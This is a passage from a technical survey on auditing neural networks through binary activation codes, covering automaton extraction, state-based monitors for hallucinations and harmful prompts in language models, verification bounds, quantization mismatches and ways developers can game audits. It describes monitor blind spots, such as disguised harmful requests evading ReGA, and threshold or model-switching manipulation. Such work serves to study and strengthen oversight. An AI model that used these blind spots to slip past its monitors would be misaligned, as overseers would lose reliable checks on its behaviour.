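The merging rule still compares activations at one moment. The method in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) gets closer to Kolen's definition by testing what the network does next. It maintains two descriptions of the network. One is an automaton that the L\* learning algorithm builds by checking whether the network accepts particular strings. The other divides the network's activations into regions, starting with a single region that contains them all.

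The program explores both descriptions together. Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. According to the automaton, there is a continuation after which one string should be accepted and the other rejected. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the automaton is wrong about either extended string, L\* uses that string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. The program splits the region only if the automaton is right about both, because the two strings then show that the region has merged network states that give different answers after the same continuation.

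The first split uses a binary code. The program picks up to ten neurons whose values differ most between the states and puts a threshold halfway across each gap, which gives up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds one region with a curved boundary. The researchers begin with many regions because a very coarse division may agree with a wrong automaton and end the search too early.

This method recovered all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds that split each neuron's range in two, on networks trained on random languages whose automata had up to ten states. This gave even the smallest network 2⁵⁰ possible codes. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were still incomplete, often had more than 60,000 states, and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They were often over 99% accurate on the strings they did cover, but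 perhaps only because nearly every network state had its own code.

Counterexamples also revealed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses and was right on all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The program found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds.

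Another network had learned to tell whether parentheses balance from training examples nested up to 11 deep. The extracted automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training examples but followed the rule only to a depth of 8. No finite automaton can follow the rule to every depth, so an auditor relying on one needs to know the depth beyond which it fails.

Extraction succeeds when the network's behaviour needs only a few states, the samples or queries reach all of them, and the tolerance or splits are fine enough to separate states that lead to different behaviour later. These conditions can fail even when accuracy is perfect. The email network's behaviour was so irregular that the last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. Even when Weiss and colleagues' two descriptions of a network agree, the automaton may not match the network,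 because both descriptions may be wrong in the same way. In one experiment the program accepted a two-state automaton that described its network poorly.

### From automata to language models

A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, too many for an automaton with a separate transition for each. Researchers therefore usually ignore which token caused a transition and record only how often the model moves from one region of its activations to another. The resulting Markov chain gives a score that may help detect abnormal behaviour, but it does not reproduce the model's output.

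*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt, using three open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. One of them produces 131,072 activation values per token. LUNA compresses these with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then divides the compressed space into a grid or clusters and fits either a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model, which adds a layer of unobserved states behind the visible ones.

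They tried 180 combinations of settings and evaluated the results with 12 measures of quality. Some concern the states themselves:

- Succinctness is how far the method reduces the number of states and transitions.
- Coverage is how many states and transitions in new data were absent from the training data.
- Sensitivity is how readily a small change in the activations changes the state.

Other measures require labels for the behaviour of interest. Preciseness, for example, compares a state's average label with the actual labels of the texts that pass through it. This is similar to checking, in rough-set theory, whether a class mixes labels.

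Song and colleagues tested whether transition probabilities differed between normal texts and abnormal ones, such as answers with invented facts. The difference was statistically significant in 20% to 64% of the settings, depending on the task and the model. About 5% would be significant by chance, so there was a real signal, but many reasonable-looking abstractions failed to capture it.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an abnormal case scores as more suspicious than a normal one (guessing gives 0.5). Averages across settings ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, and the best settings reached between 0.65 and 0.90. These averages overstate overall performance because they include only settings that passed the significance test.

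As expected, preciseness correlated strongly with detection (0.81 to 1.00), since both depend on how well the states separate the same labels. An auditor without labels for a rare behaviour cannot calculate preciseness.

### Does the order of the states matter?

*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method, PoLLMgraph, to detect false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PoLLMgraph's best AUROC was 0.88, compared with at most 0.67 for the earlier methods tested. The method worked well with only 82 labelled answers. The labels came from a fine-tuned language model rather than from people.

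Their hidden Markov models scored 0.83 to 0.88, much better than plain Markov chains, which scored 0.64 to 0.73. In LUNA, however, the top-ranked models were all plain chains. The two methods attach labels to states differently, so neither result shows which kind of model is better.

Zhu and colleagues attribute their success to the way the model moves between states. Their final formula gives reason to doubt this. To simplify the calculation, they assume that each hidden state depends only on whether the answer is false and not on the previous state. The probability of the visible states o₁ to oₙ, given the label y, then becomes a product with one factor per token:

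P(o₁, …, oₙ | y) ∝ Πₜ Σₛ P(s | y) P(oₜ | s)

The score is a product, so the same visible states in reverse order would get the same score. Their order affects how the program learns the hidden states, but not how it scores a new answer once it has learned them.

Some mistakes suggest that the states partly reflect how ordinary an answer sounds. The method accepted a false answer that the universe consists of parallel universes with their own timelines. It rejected a true answer about eating watermelon seeds, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the unusual combination of words caused the error.

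Detection was also weaker on unfamiliar material. When fitted to some categories of question and tested on others, the method had an AUROC of about 0.7. When fitted to a different dataset, the hidden Markov version reached 0.74 to 0.77 on TruthfulQA, down from 0.85 to 0.88 on the same two models.

### How many states does a detector need?

LUNA's best settings ranged from 125 possible states to more than 100 billion, most of which no text could have reached. PoLLMgraph used 250 states by default and performed better with more. *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026) needed only 32 because it only had to distinguish safe text from harmful text.

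ReGA starts from a contrastive dataset of ordinary and openly harmful requests. The default version uses 256 safe and 64 harmful requests, each with and without a reply. ReGA takes the activations at the model's middle layer, reduces them to eight numbers and groups the results into 32 clusters, which serve as the states. A state's safety score is its rough membership in the safe set, meaning the share of its training examples that are safe. A text's total score is the sum of the safety scores of its last three states and the probabilities, in safe text, of the two transitions between them.

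On new examples from the same two sources, ReGA averaged an AUROC of 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations across six models. For prompts, the state scores alone gave 0.920 and the transitions alone gave 0.865, so the transitions added useful information.

The next table shows the AUROC on prompts for one model, Vicuna, with different numbers of states and of directions kept from the activations.

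| States | 2 directions | 4 directions | 8 directions | 16 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
| 16 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.870 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

Five runs with the default settings ranged from 0.965 to 1.000 because the clustering starts at random, so most of these differences could be chance. The clearest drops occur when a few states cover many directions. But eight states and two directions reached 0.988, which suggests that these two groups of examples are easy to tell apart.

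### What one dataset can leave out

Harmful requests from other sources were harder to detect. With the threshold that worked best on the contrastive dataset, ReGA classified 97% of new prompts from the original sources correctly. It detected between 81% and 93% of harmful prompts in three other collections, and only 35% of harmful requests that someone had reworded to disguise them. The results also varied by topic:

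| Kind of harmful request | Share detected, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 76% |
| Hate speech | 72% |
| Help with crimes or torts | 47% |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 36% |

Wei and colleagues describe this as desirable generalization, but an auditor concerned with the last two kinds would miss most of them with this method. The high AUROC does not reflect these misses because the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples.

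Coarse symbols do not explain all of these misses. A small neural network trained on activations from the same contrastive dataset detected 56% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, one of the other collections, while ReGA detected 81%. The symbols may have helped by keeping the detector from learning accidental details of a few hundred examples.

The choice of directions is a more likely cause. Wei and colleagues write that their directions best separate safe from harmful inputs, but principal component analysis ignores the labels and finds the directions in which all the examples vary most. A question about primary colours and a request for a malicious script differ in topic and wording as well as in harm, so the directions may reflect any of these differences.

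If h is the list of activations and r₁ to r₈ are the directions, ReGA keeps only the eight products

(r₁·h, r₂·h, …, r₈·h)

In a typical model of the size they tested, h has 4,096 numbers, which the method reduces to eight by projecting h onto eight directions. If two inputs' activations differ only at right angles to all eight directions, the inputs get the same eight numbers and the same state. Suppose that sound and dangerous medical advice differ in this way, and that the contrastive dataset contains only sound advice. Both kinds then get a state with a high safety score. Increasing the number of states from 32 to 32,000 could not separate them, because the projection removes the difference before clustering.

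Replacing either half of the contrastive dataset with another collection hardly changed the AUROC, which averaged between 0.977 and 0.995 for three models. But each new combination still paired ordinary requests with openly harmful ones. An auditor would need labelled examples of dangerous advice to find out whether the states can register it. The auditor would first use the examples to test the existing directions and, if those directions fail, to fit new ones.

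## When can an audit based on binary readings be trusted?

Binary readings can support a conclusion about a network in any of four situations: the network itself computes with the bits the auditor reads, a proof covers every activation that a code stands for, the auditor has tested enough inputs with each code, or the auditor relies only on codes that settle the question and sends the other cases for closer inspection. In each situation, the network in use must also be the one the auditor examined.

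### Networks that compute with the auditor's bits

In a binarized neural network, each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use the fact that each neuron's output then depends only on a count. For example, a neuron that is on when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 0.5 is on when at least two of these conditions hold: x₁ is on, x₂ is on, x₃ is off. A SAT solver, which looks for 0/1 values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, can handle such counts without rounding error. Jia and Rinard used one to check whether small changes to an image could change a network's answer. This was 338 to 2,441 times faster than exact verification of ordinary networks of the same design.

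Even these networks are not binary throughout. The last layer gives each category a graded score, and the network picks the category with the highest score. The bits of the last hidden layer determine the answer, but an auditor who recorded only whether each final score was positive could find two positive scores and not know which was higher. Other designs, such as the XNOR-Net networks in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), mix binary and ordinary parts throughout, so the bits may be only part of what later layers receive.

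Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, trained language models to compute with discrete symbols. At chosen places, the model compares its activations with a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces them with the sum of the k most similar vectors. But the model also has a residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result, and this carries information past any single codebook.

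An auditor who records the codebook choices at one layer therefore misses whatever earlier layers added. If every attention head has a codebook, the auditor can close this gap by recording the heads' choices in all layers. Heads are the only components that bring in information from earlier in the text, so their choices at the current position, along with the current token and its position, determine the model's next-token prediction. If only the other components have codebooks, the heads' exact values still affect the prediction.

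One of Tamkin and colleagues' experiments shows how much an audit of a single layer can miss. They trained a small model on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, and found codebook vectors that stood for particular states. Swapping these vectors in several layers at once made the model predict almost as if the machine were in a different state, while swapping them in only one layer had a much smaller effect.

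Making computation discrete can also reduce a model's accuracy. In a model with 410 million parameters, codebooks that chose eight vectors per attention head lowered next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The guarantee applies only to the retrained model, so an auditor cannot use it for a model already deployed without codebooks.

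Concept models with hard concepts offer the same guarantee if the label predictor receives only those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that several concept models also give the predictor a second, unrestricted representation of the input. Two inputs with identical concepts can then get different labels.

### Proofs that cover every activation with the same code

Even when the network does not compute with bits, an auditor may still be able to prove that every activation that maps to a given code leads to a safe output. There are usually too many of these activations to check one at a time, so abstract interpretation calculates with whole sets of values. In its simplest form, it replaces each number with an interval and works out the lowest and highest possible result of every step.

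The final interval is an over-approximation, so it contains every output that can occur and perhaps some that cannot. If the whole interval is safe, the network is safe on that class. If part of the interval is unsafe, the auditor cannot tell whether the network ever produces the unsafe outputs.

Suppose that a class contains all activations with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0.6 and 1. The next two neurons and the output compute

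h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + 1 − b

y = h₁ − h₂

and the output is unsafe if y is below 0. The two a's cancel, so y = 2b − 1, which lies between 0.2 and 1. The class is safe. But interval arithmetic puts h₁ between 0.6 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1.4, so it puts y between −0.8 and 2. It treats the a in h₁ and the a in h₂ as if they could differ. If the auditor divides a's range into eight equal parts and repeats the calculation for each, the lowest possible y is 0.075 every time, which completes the proof. More advanced methods keep track of formulas in a and b, so they can cancel a directly.

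A proof for one code may leave much of a behaviour uncovered. Geng and colleagues studied the situations in which ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, recommends a weak left turn. Proofs for the immediate surroundings of three examples covered 4.2% of these situations. A proof for an activation pattern learned from all of these situations, with unnecessary neurons removed, covered 32.4%.

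Geng and colleagues also describe a circularity. People use machine learning for tasks they cannot define precisely, but a proof needs a precise definition. For example, it is easy to write a formula for "the output is a weak left turn" but not for "the answer is honest."

### How wide a class can be

A different proof uses a limit on how fast the output can change. Let F be the score that the later layers compute from the activations. Suppose that, for any two lists of activations u and v,

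|F(u) − F(v)| ≤ L |u − v|

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. The diameter of a class, d, is the largest distance between any two of its members, so their scores differ by at most L × d. Testing one member can therefore be enough. If a positive score means "safe" and the tested member scores more than L × d, every other member's score is also positive.

In the road-scene network, the output was "car" when the wheel neuron's activation exceeded 5. Let the score be the activation minus 5, so that L = 1 and a positive score means "car". An image with an activation of 8 scores 3. If its symbol covers activations from 6 to 8, the diameter is 2, which is less than the score, so the auditor can conclude that every activation with that symbol produces "car". If the symbol covers activations from 1 to 8, the diameter is 7 and the proof fails, as it should, because an activation of 1.2 produces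 "bicycle".

The original symbol stood for every activation above 1. That class has no upper limit, so its diameter is infinite and the bound is useless to the auditor. Bounded intervals avoid this problem. The two-bit codes in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* still have an open-ended top range, but an auditor can set the highest threshold at the largest training value, so that only activations larger than any in the training data get the open-ended symbol.

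With several neurons, the interval widths combine:

d = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Forty neurons with intervals of width 1 give a diameter of about 6.3. The constant L can also be large. For a ReLU network, a safe value is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Five later layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of up to 2 give L = 32, even if the network never stretches a vector that much in practice. Reading neurons close to the output leaves fewer norms to multiply and usually makes the bound more useful.

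### Testing enough inputs with each code

Without a proof, an auditor can test inputs from each class. If at least 1% of the inputs in a class are unsafe, the chance that n independent samples all turn out safe is at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if 299 samples are all safe, the auditor can rule out an unsafe share of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

| Safe samples, with no unsafe ones | Unsafe share ruled out at 95% confidence |
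|---|---|
| 1 | 95% or more |
| 2 | 78% or more |
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 100 | 3% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

With both thresholds at 0.5, two inputs in the ten-input example had code 00, and both were safe. Rough-set theory puts them in the lower approximation of the safe set, which is correct for the table. But two safe inputs are also consistent with an unsafe share of up to 78% among future inputs with code 00.

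The number of samples needed grows quickly with the length of the code. Twenty neurons allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 codes, so testing each one 299 times could take about 314 million samples. The total would be lower if many codes never occur, but rare codes require many inputs to test. If a code appears once in 100,000 inputs, the auditor has to run about 30 million inputs to collect 299 examples, unless examples can be generated directly.

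Finer codes tend to produce purer classes, but they leave fewer samples in each. If 10,000 labelled inputs are spread evenly, an auditor can have 33 classes of 299 samples each, enough for the 32 possible classes of a five-neuron code.

The 95% confidence level also applies to only one class at a time. If 1,000 classes each had an unsafe share of exactly 1%, about 50 of them would pass the test by chance. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 results together, the auditor needs 986 safe samples per class. Covering all 1,048,576 codes takes 1,678 safe samples per class.

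The auditor also cannot use the samples to judge inputs from a different source. A class that is 99.9% safe in ordinary conversations may be much less safe in medical ones, even though the codes are the same.

### Sending uncertain cases for inspection

An auditor can defer a verdict on some codes. In 1990, Yiyu Yao and colleagues added decision losses to rough-set theory and called the result decision-theoretic rough sets. The University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the three possible decisions as acceptance, rejection and deferral.

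Suppose that certifying an unsafe case costs 100, inspecting any case costs 1, and blocking a safe case costs 5. Correct decisions to certify or block cost nothing. If p is the unsafe share of a class, the expected costs per case are

- certify: 100p
- inspect: 1
- block: 5(1 − p)

Certifying is cheapest when the unsafe share p is below 1%, and blocking is cheapest when p is above 80%. Between these values, the auditor should inspect. Code 11 in the ten-input example has an unsafe share of 25%, so certifying would cost 25 on average, blocking 3.75 and inspecting 1. If inspecting cost more than about 4.76, it would never be the cheapest choice, and the auditor would certify when p is below about 4.76% and block when it is higher.

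These limits are only as reliable as the loss estimates used to set them, and Liu, Yao and Li call estimating losses a main difficulty of the method. If the loss from certifying an unsafe case were 10,000 instead of 100, the limit for certifying would drop from 1% to 0.01%. An auditor would then need 29,956 safe samples instead of 299 to show that a class met the limit.

The auditor also has to estimate p, which is risky for small classes. If x10 were missing from the table, an auditor following the rule would certify code 11 based on three safe inputs. A more careful auditor would use the highest share consistent with the samples, which is 63% for three safe samples, and would send code 11 to inspection.

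Deferral works only if the inspector has the time and access needed to check the activations, the original input or the network's actual output.

### The audited network and the deployed one

All these arguments can fail if the deployed network does its arithmetic differently. Developers often quantize a network before deployment, storing its weights and activations in fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a small device. This changes the network itself, unlike an auditor's binarization.

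Adding bits can move a value to the wrong side of a threshold. The number 5/16 (0.3125) rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three (rounding ties upwards). An auditor with a threshold at 0.3 would record these as 1, 0 and 1. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) use the same effect in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* to construct a network that withstands small changes to its input at one and three digits but not at two.

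They then tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons. An image counted as robust if the network classified it correctly and no change of one or two grey levels per pixel could alter the answer. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished.

| Bits | Correct | Robust | Robust in exact arithmetic but not here | Robust here but not in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
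| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose, but some images were robust at 7 bits and not at 9 or 10. At 6 bits, a proof for the exact network would have been wrong for a quarter of the images.

Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and looked for the largest difference in predicted scores between two students who were identical except for gender. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision, while the largest difference rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits. An auditor who compared only average errors would have concluded that quantization did no harm.

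Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, and its results depend on the order of the steps. Calculated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. A neuron that performed this sum would be off at 32 bits and on at 64. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build networks that behave differently in different environments. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same kind of processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one. None of the verifiers they tested could be relied on to detect this, because the verifiers bound the result of exact arithmetic, not every result a deployed network might produce.

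The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three normally trained image classifiers for test images with a false certificate of robustness and found none at the usual size of perturbation. When Murray added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors, the search found 24 false certificates among the digit classifier's 9,549. The change lowered that classifier's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%.

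Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no larger value of L can account for it. Murray's solution is to add a separate allowance for rounding. Applied to the class-diameter bound, this means that the tested member's score must exceed

L × d + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ is the largest possible rounding error for the tested member and E₂ the largest for any member of the class. Proofs can also model the low-precision arithmetic directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for the usual kind of specification, this problem is still in NP, the same broad class of difficulty as verification in exact arithmetic. That is encouraging in theory, though large networks are still out of reach.

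Auditors may not know which version of a model people are running. A developer's digital signature usually covers the original model, while someone else produces the smaller, quantized copy that people download. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular online collections of quantized language-model files and found that none recorded the full software environment used to make the copies. For four collections that disclosed their other inputs, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly, but only after working out settings that the documentation omitted.

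An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by auditing the quantized file itself and publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The hash does not cover the processor, the software or the number of inputs processed together, so the auditor should also run test inputs on the deployed system and count how many symbols and safety labels differ from those in the audit.

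### Checks an auditor can run

A conclusion that depends on one threshold deserves less trust than one that holds for many thresholds. The next table shows the ten-input example with different thresholds for neuron a and neuron b's threshold fixed at 0.5. Each range includes its lower end.

| Threshold on neuron a | Inputs whose code settles the safety label |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 50% |
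| 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.9 or above | 40% |

Small changes to the threshold around 0.5 don't affect the result, so an auditor who tried only 0.45 and 0.55 would think the result was stable. The sweep has to cover the neuron's whole range. Since the best threshold was chosen after looking at x10, the auditor should also test it on new unsafe examples.

The auditor can also search for two inputs, x and y, that share a code but differ in safety:

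code(x) = code(y), F(x) safe, F(y) unsafe

Giacobbe and colleagues found their pairs of students in a similar way, by giving a solver two copies of the network and requiring the inputs to match in everything but gender. If the solver proves that no two inputs in the search have the same code but different safety labels, the code determines the label for all of those inputs. If it finds such a pair, the auditor can split the class of inputs that share that code, as Weiss and colleagues did with counterexamples from recurrent networks.

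Checking robustness takes a lot of computing. For the 890-neuron digit classifier, the median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10. Larger networks need faster searches that follow the slope of the output, but these can miss attacks. At 7 bits, the one Giacobbe and colleagues tried missed attacks on about one in ten of the vulnerable images. If such a search finds no attack, that is evidence that a class is safe, but not proof.

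An audit should report fidelity separately for safe and unsafe inputs, with the number of examples of each. If the rulebook caught every unsafe input but there were only ten, that is weak evidence. By the same calculation as for clean samples, it rules out only miss rates of 26% or more.

Finally, the auditor should keep the continuous activations as well as the binary codes. If an unsafe input turns up later, the auditor can then check whether a different threshold would have separated it from the inputs judged safe. For 40 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the codes take up 50 kilobytes and the activations, at 32 bits each, take up 1.6 megabytes. For a language model with 4,096 activations per token in each layer, the activations for a million tokens would take up about 8 gigabytes per layer at 16 bits each, so an auditor might keep only a random sample and every case from a mixed class.

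## When could someone exploit the auditor's thresholds?

Inputs that a network treats differently can end up with the same code by accident. A developer who wanted to hide unsafe behaviour could also bring this about deliberately, under three conditions:

- The developer knows the thresholds, can predict them or chooses them.
- The developer can influence the network's representations, for instance through the training data.
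- The network's behaviour varies within at least one indiscernibility class.

Inputs that behave differently can end up in the same class by accident. This happened with both thresholds at 0.5, where the unsafe input x10 had the same code as x7, x8 and x9. A mixed class is therefore not evidence of bad intent, but a user who discovers one can still exploit it.

The closest research is on fairness audits, where a company may gain by making a model look fairer than it is. None of these studies tests whether someone could deliberately exploit a rough-set audit, so applying their results to binary codes requires some inference.

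### The average input and the worst one

If an auditor draws one of the four inputs with code 11 at random, the chance of drawing x10, the unsafe one, is 25%. Someone who wants the network to misbehave and knows that x10 causes this will choose it every time. Adding a million safe inputs with the same code would make x10 almost impossible to draw at random, but that person could still choose it.

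Rough membership, the fraction of inputs in a class that are unsafe, describes the risk only when inputs arrive at random. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the auditor needs the upper approximation of the unsafe set, which includes every class with at least one unsafe input. Even this covers only the inputs in the table, and the adversary can look for others.

Someone who chooses which inputs to submit can also change whether certifying, inspecting or blocking is the best choice. Suppose again that certifying an unsafe case causes a loss of 100 and inspecting any case causes a loss of 1. For a class with an unsafe share of 0.1%, certifying causes an average loss of 0.1 per case, so it looks better than inspecting. If someone always submits the unsafe input, certifying causes a loss of 100 each time, which makes it worse than inspecting.

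### Changing the model after the audit

A company can pass an audit honestly and then replace the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, define a kind of audit that would survive this. They assume that the auditor knows what family of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers, and can ask the model for its decisions on chosen inputs. Let S be those inputs, h\* the audited model, μ the property of interest and μ̂ the auditor's estimate of it. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if

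|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h in the family that gives the same answers as h\* on S. The company can then switch to any model that agrees with the recorded answers, and the estimate will still be right to within ε.

Random sampling does not guarantee that the auditor's estimate will stay accurate if the company can change its model after the audit. Suppose a group has 200 loan applicants, and the auditor checks the model's decisions on 100 of them, chosen at random. The model accepts 50, so the auditor estimates an acceptance rate of 50%, which is probably correct to within ten percentage points. If the family of models available to the company is flexible enough, the company can later change its decisions on the other 100 applicants however it likes while keeping every decision the auditor recorded. The acceptance rate for the whole group could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

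A developer has similar freedom when the auditor uses a table of codes. If the auditor has tested two inputs with code 00 and found both safe, a new network can behave differently on every other input with that code without contradicting the audit.

Knowing the family of models helps when a few answers determine many others, as they do for simple linear models. Yan and Zhang describe a method that needs the fewest questions in the worst case of any deterministic method. Even estimating how many questions it needs takes too much computation in general, so they also offer a faster randomized method that may need more.

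For flexible models, choosing the questions cleverly may not help at all. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no strategy can beat random sampling if the family can produce any pattern of answers. They measure the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the auditor has asked about a share s₀ of one group and s₁ of the other, the range still open to the company has width

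2 − (s₀ + s₁)

An auditor who checks 10% of both groups therefore leaves 1.8 of the original 2 open.

Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 configurations of four types of model on three datasets, again auditing 10% of the data. On the two larger datasets, linear models and simple perceptrons left the company little room to manipulate. The most flexible models left almost the whole range open to manipulation on data about incomes and students' exam results, and a smaller part of it on data about reoffending. The tests did not include large neural networks, but these can also fit very large training sets almost perfectly. The researchers hope these results will persuade regulators to demand more than the ability to query a model. For example, an auditor with access to the deployed model file could detect a switch by comparing hashes.

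### Choosing a threshold after seeing the results

A developer who chooses the thresholds may be able to exploit them without changing the network. After seeing x10 in the ten-input example, the developer could raise neuron a's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, keep b's at 0.5, and report that the codes separate every safe input from every unsafe one. But a new unsafe input with activations of 0.75 on a and 0.9 on b would get code 01, the same code as five safe inputs.

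The perfect score could also be a coincidence, since even an irrelevant neuron has a 1 in 10 chance of being highest on x10. If the developer can choose among 22 such neurons that vary independently, there is a 90% chance that a threshold isolates x10 on at least one of them.

An auditor can correct for repeated attempts only if the developer discloses them. If the developer tried 20 sets of thresholds and reported the best, the auditor should require 597 safe samples instead of 299 to rule out an unsafe share of 1% in a class.

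In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much someone can gain by choosing among whole models in this way. They trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four datasets, varying factors such as the model type, settings and random starting point. They kept the models whose prediction error was at most 1% worse than that of a reference model chosen in good faith. For each person in the test data, they then checked whether any of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

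| What the models predict | Decisions someone could reverse, one measure of error | Decisions someone could reverse, several measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity loans | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest within two years | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Credit risk in Germany | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The additional measures covered how well a model ranked people, whether its probabilities were realistic and whether it treated groups equally. They made selection harder but did not prevent it.

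Model selection also affected the overall conclusions. The reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. Other models with nearly the same error gave figures from −11% to 48%, where a negative figure means that climate change reduced the risk. With the additional measures, the range narrowed to between 1% and 32%.

Chou and colleagues argue that even an auditor with the training data and code would miss this kind of selection, because the disclosed code does produce the chosen model. The auditor would catch it only if the developer had to register in advance how it would choose a model. They found no such requirement in the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they reviewed, although some researchers register plans voluntarily.

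Searching through thresholds takes much less computation than searching through models, since it requires no retraining. Two candidate thresholds for each of 40 neurons give about 1.1 trillion combinations. An auditor who keeps adjusting thresholds until the results look clean makes the same error, even without intending to deceive anyone.

### Rulebooks that make a network look better

A rulebook extracted from codes is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. A company could give an auditor a surrogate that matches most of the network's decisions but looks fairer, a practice known as fairwashing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, 2021) found that such surrogates can also rationalize later decisions not used to build them. They expect fairwashing to be hard to detect in practice.

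Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, explain one reason. Even an honest surrogate can make an unfair model look fairer, because it copies the model imperfectly. Let T be the share of the model's positive decisions that the surrogate reproduces, and F the share of its negative decisions that the surrogate turns into positive ones. If T and F are the same for both groups, then

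surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

where the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. If the model's gap is 20 percentage points, T is 90% and F is 10%, the surrogate's gap is 16 points. Four points have disappeared without any dishonesty.

Their detector therefore checks whether the surrogate makes different errors for different groups. To make an unfair model look fair, a surrogate typically has to add positive decisions for one group or remove them for the other, so T and F diverge. The detector raises an alarm when a measure of this divergence exceeds a set limit.

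Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested the detector against a developer who knows how it works. One model of reoffending had a gap of 21.4 points. With the limit at 0.2, the developer could produce a surrogate with no gap and avoid detection. With the limit at 0.1, the smallest gap the developer could achieve was 10.7 points, which still hid half of the unfairness. They write that a developer who evades detection can only achieve gaps above 10%, but that is not true at the looser limit. A very strict limit could flag honest surrogates, because they also make somewhat different errors for different groups.

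An auditor of binary codes could make a similar comparison. If a rulebook misclassifies unsafe answers as safe much more often in medical conversations than elsewhere, it deserves a closer look, even if its overall fidelity is high.

The comparison requires the network's real decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its formal model of an audit, that an auditor cannot detect fairwashing without an outside reference, and proposes adding a second, trusted source. In the setting Shamsabadi and colleagues study, users provide this reference by sending the auditor the decisions they received.

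### A defence that defeated its own test

Discretization has also misled evaluators when nobody meant to deceive them. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman, Roy and colleagues tried to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples by converting each pixel value into a thermometer code before feeding it to the network. They combined this with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they reported 79.16% accuracy under the strongest attack then known, up from a previous best of 50.00%.

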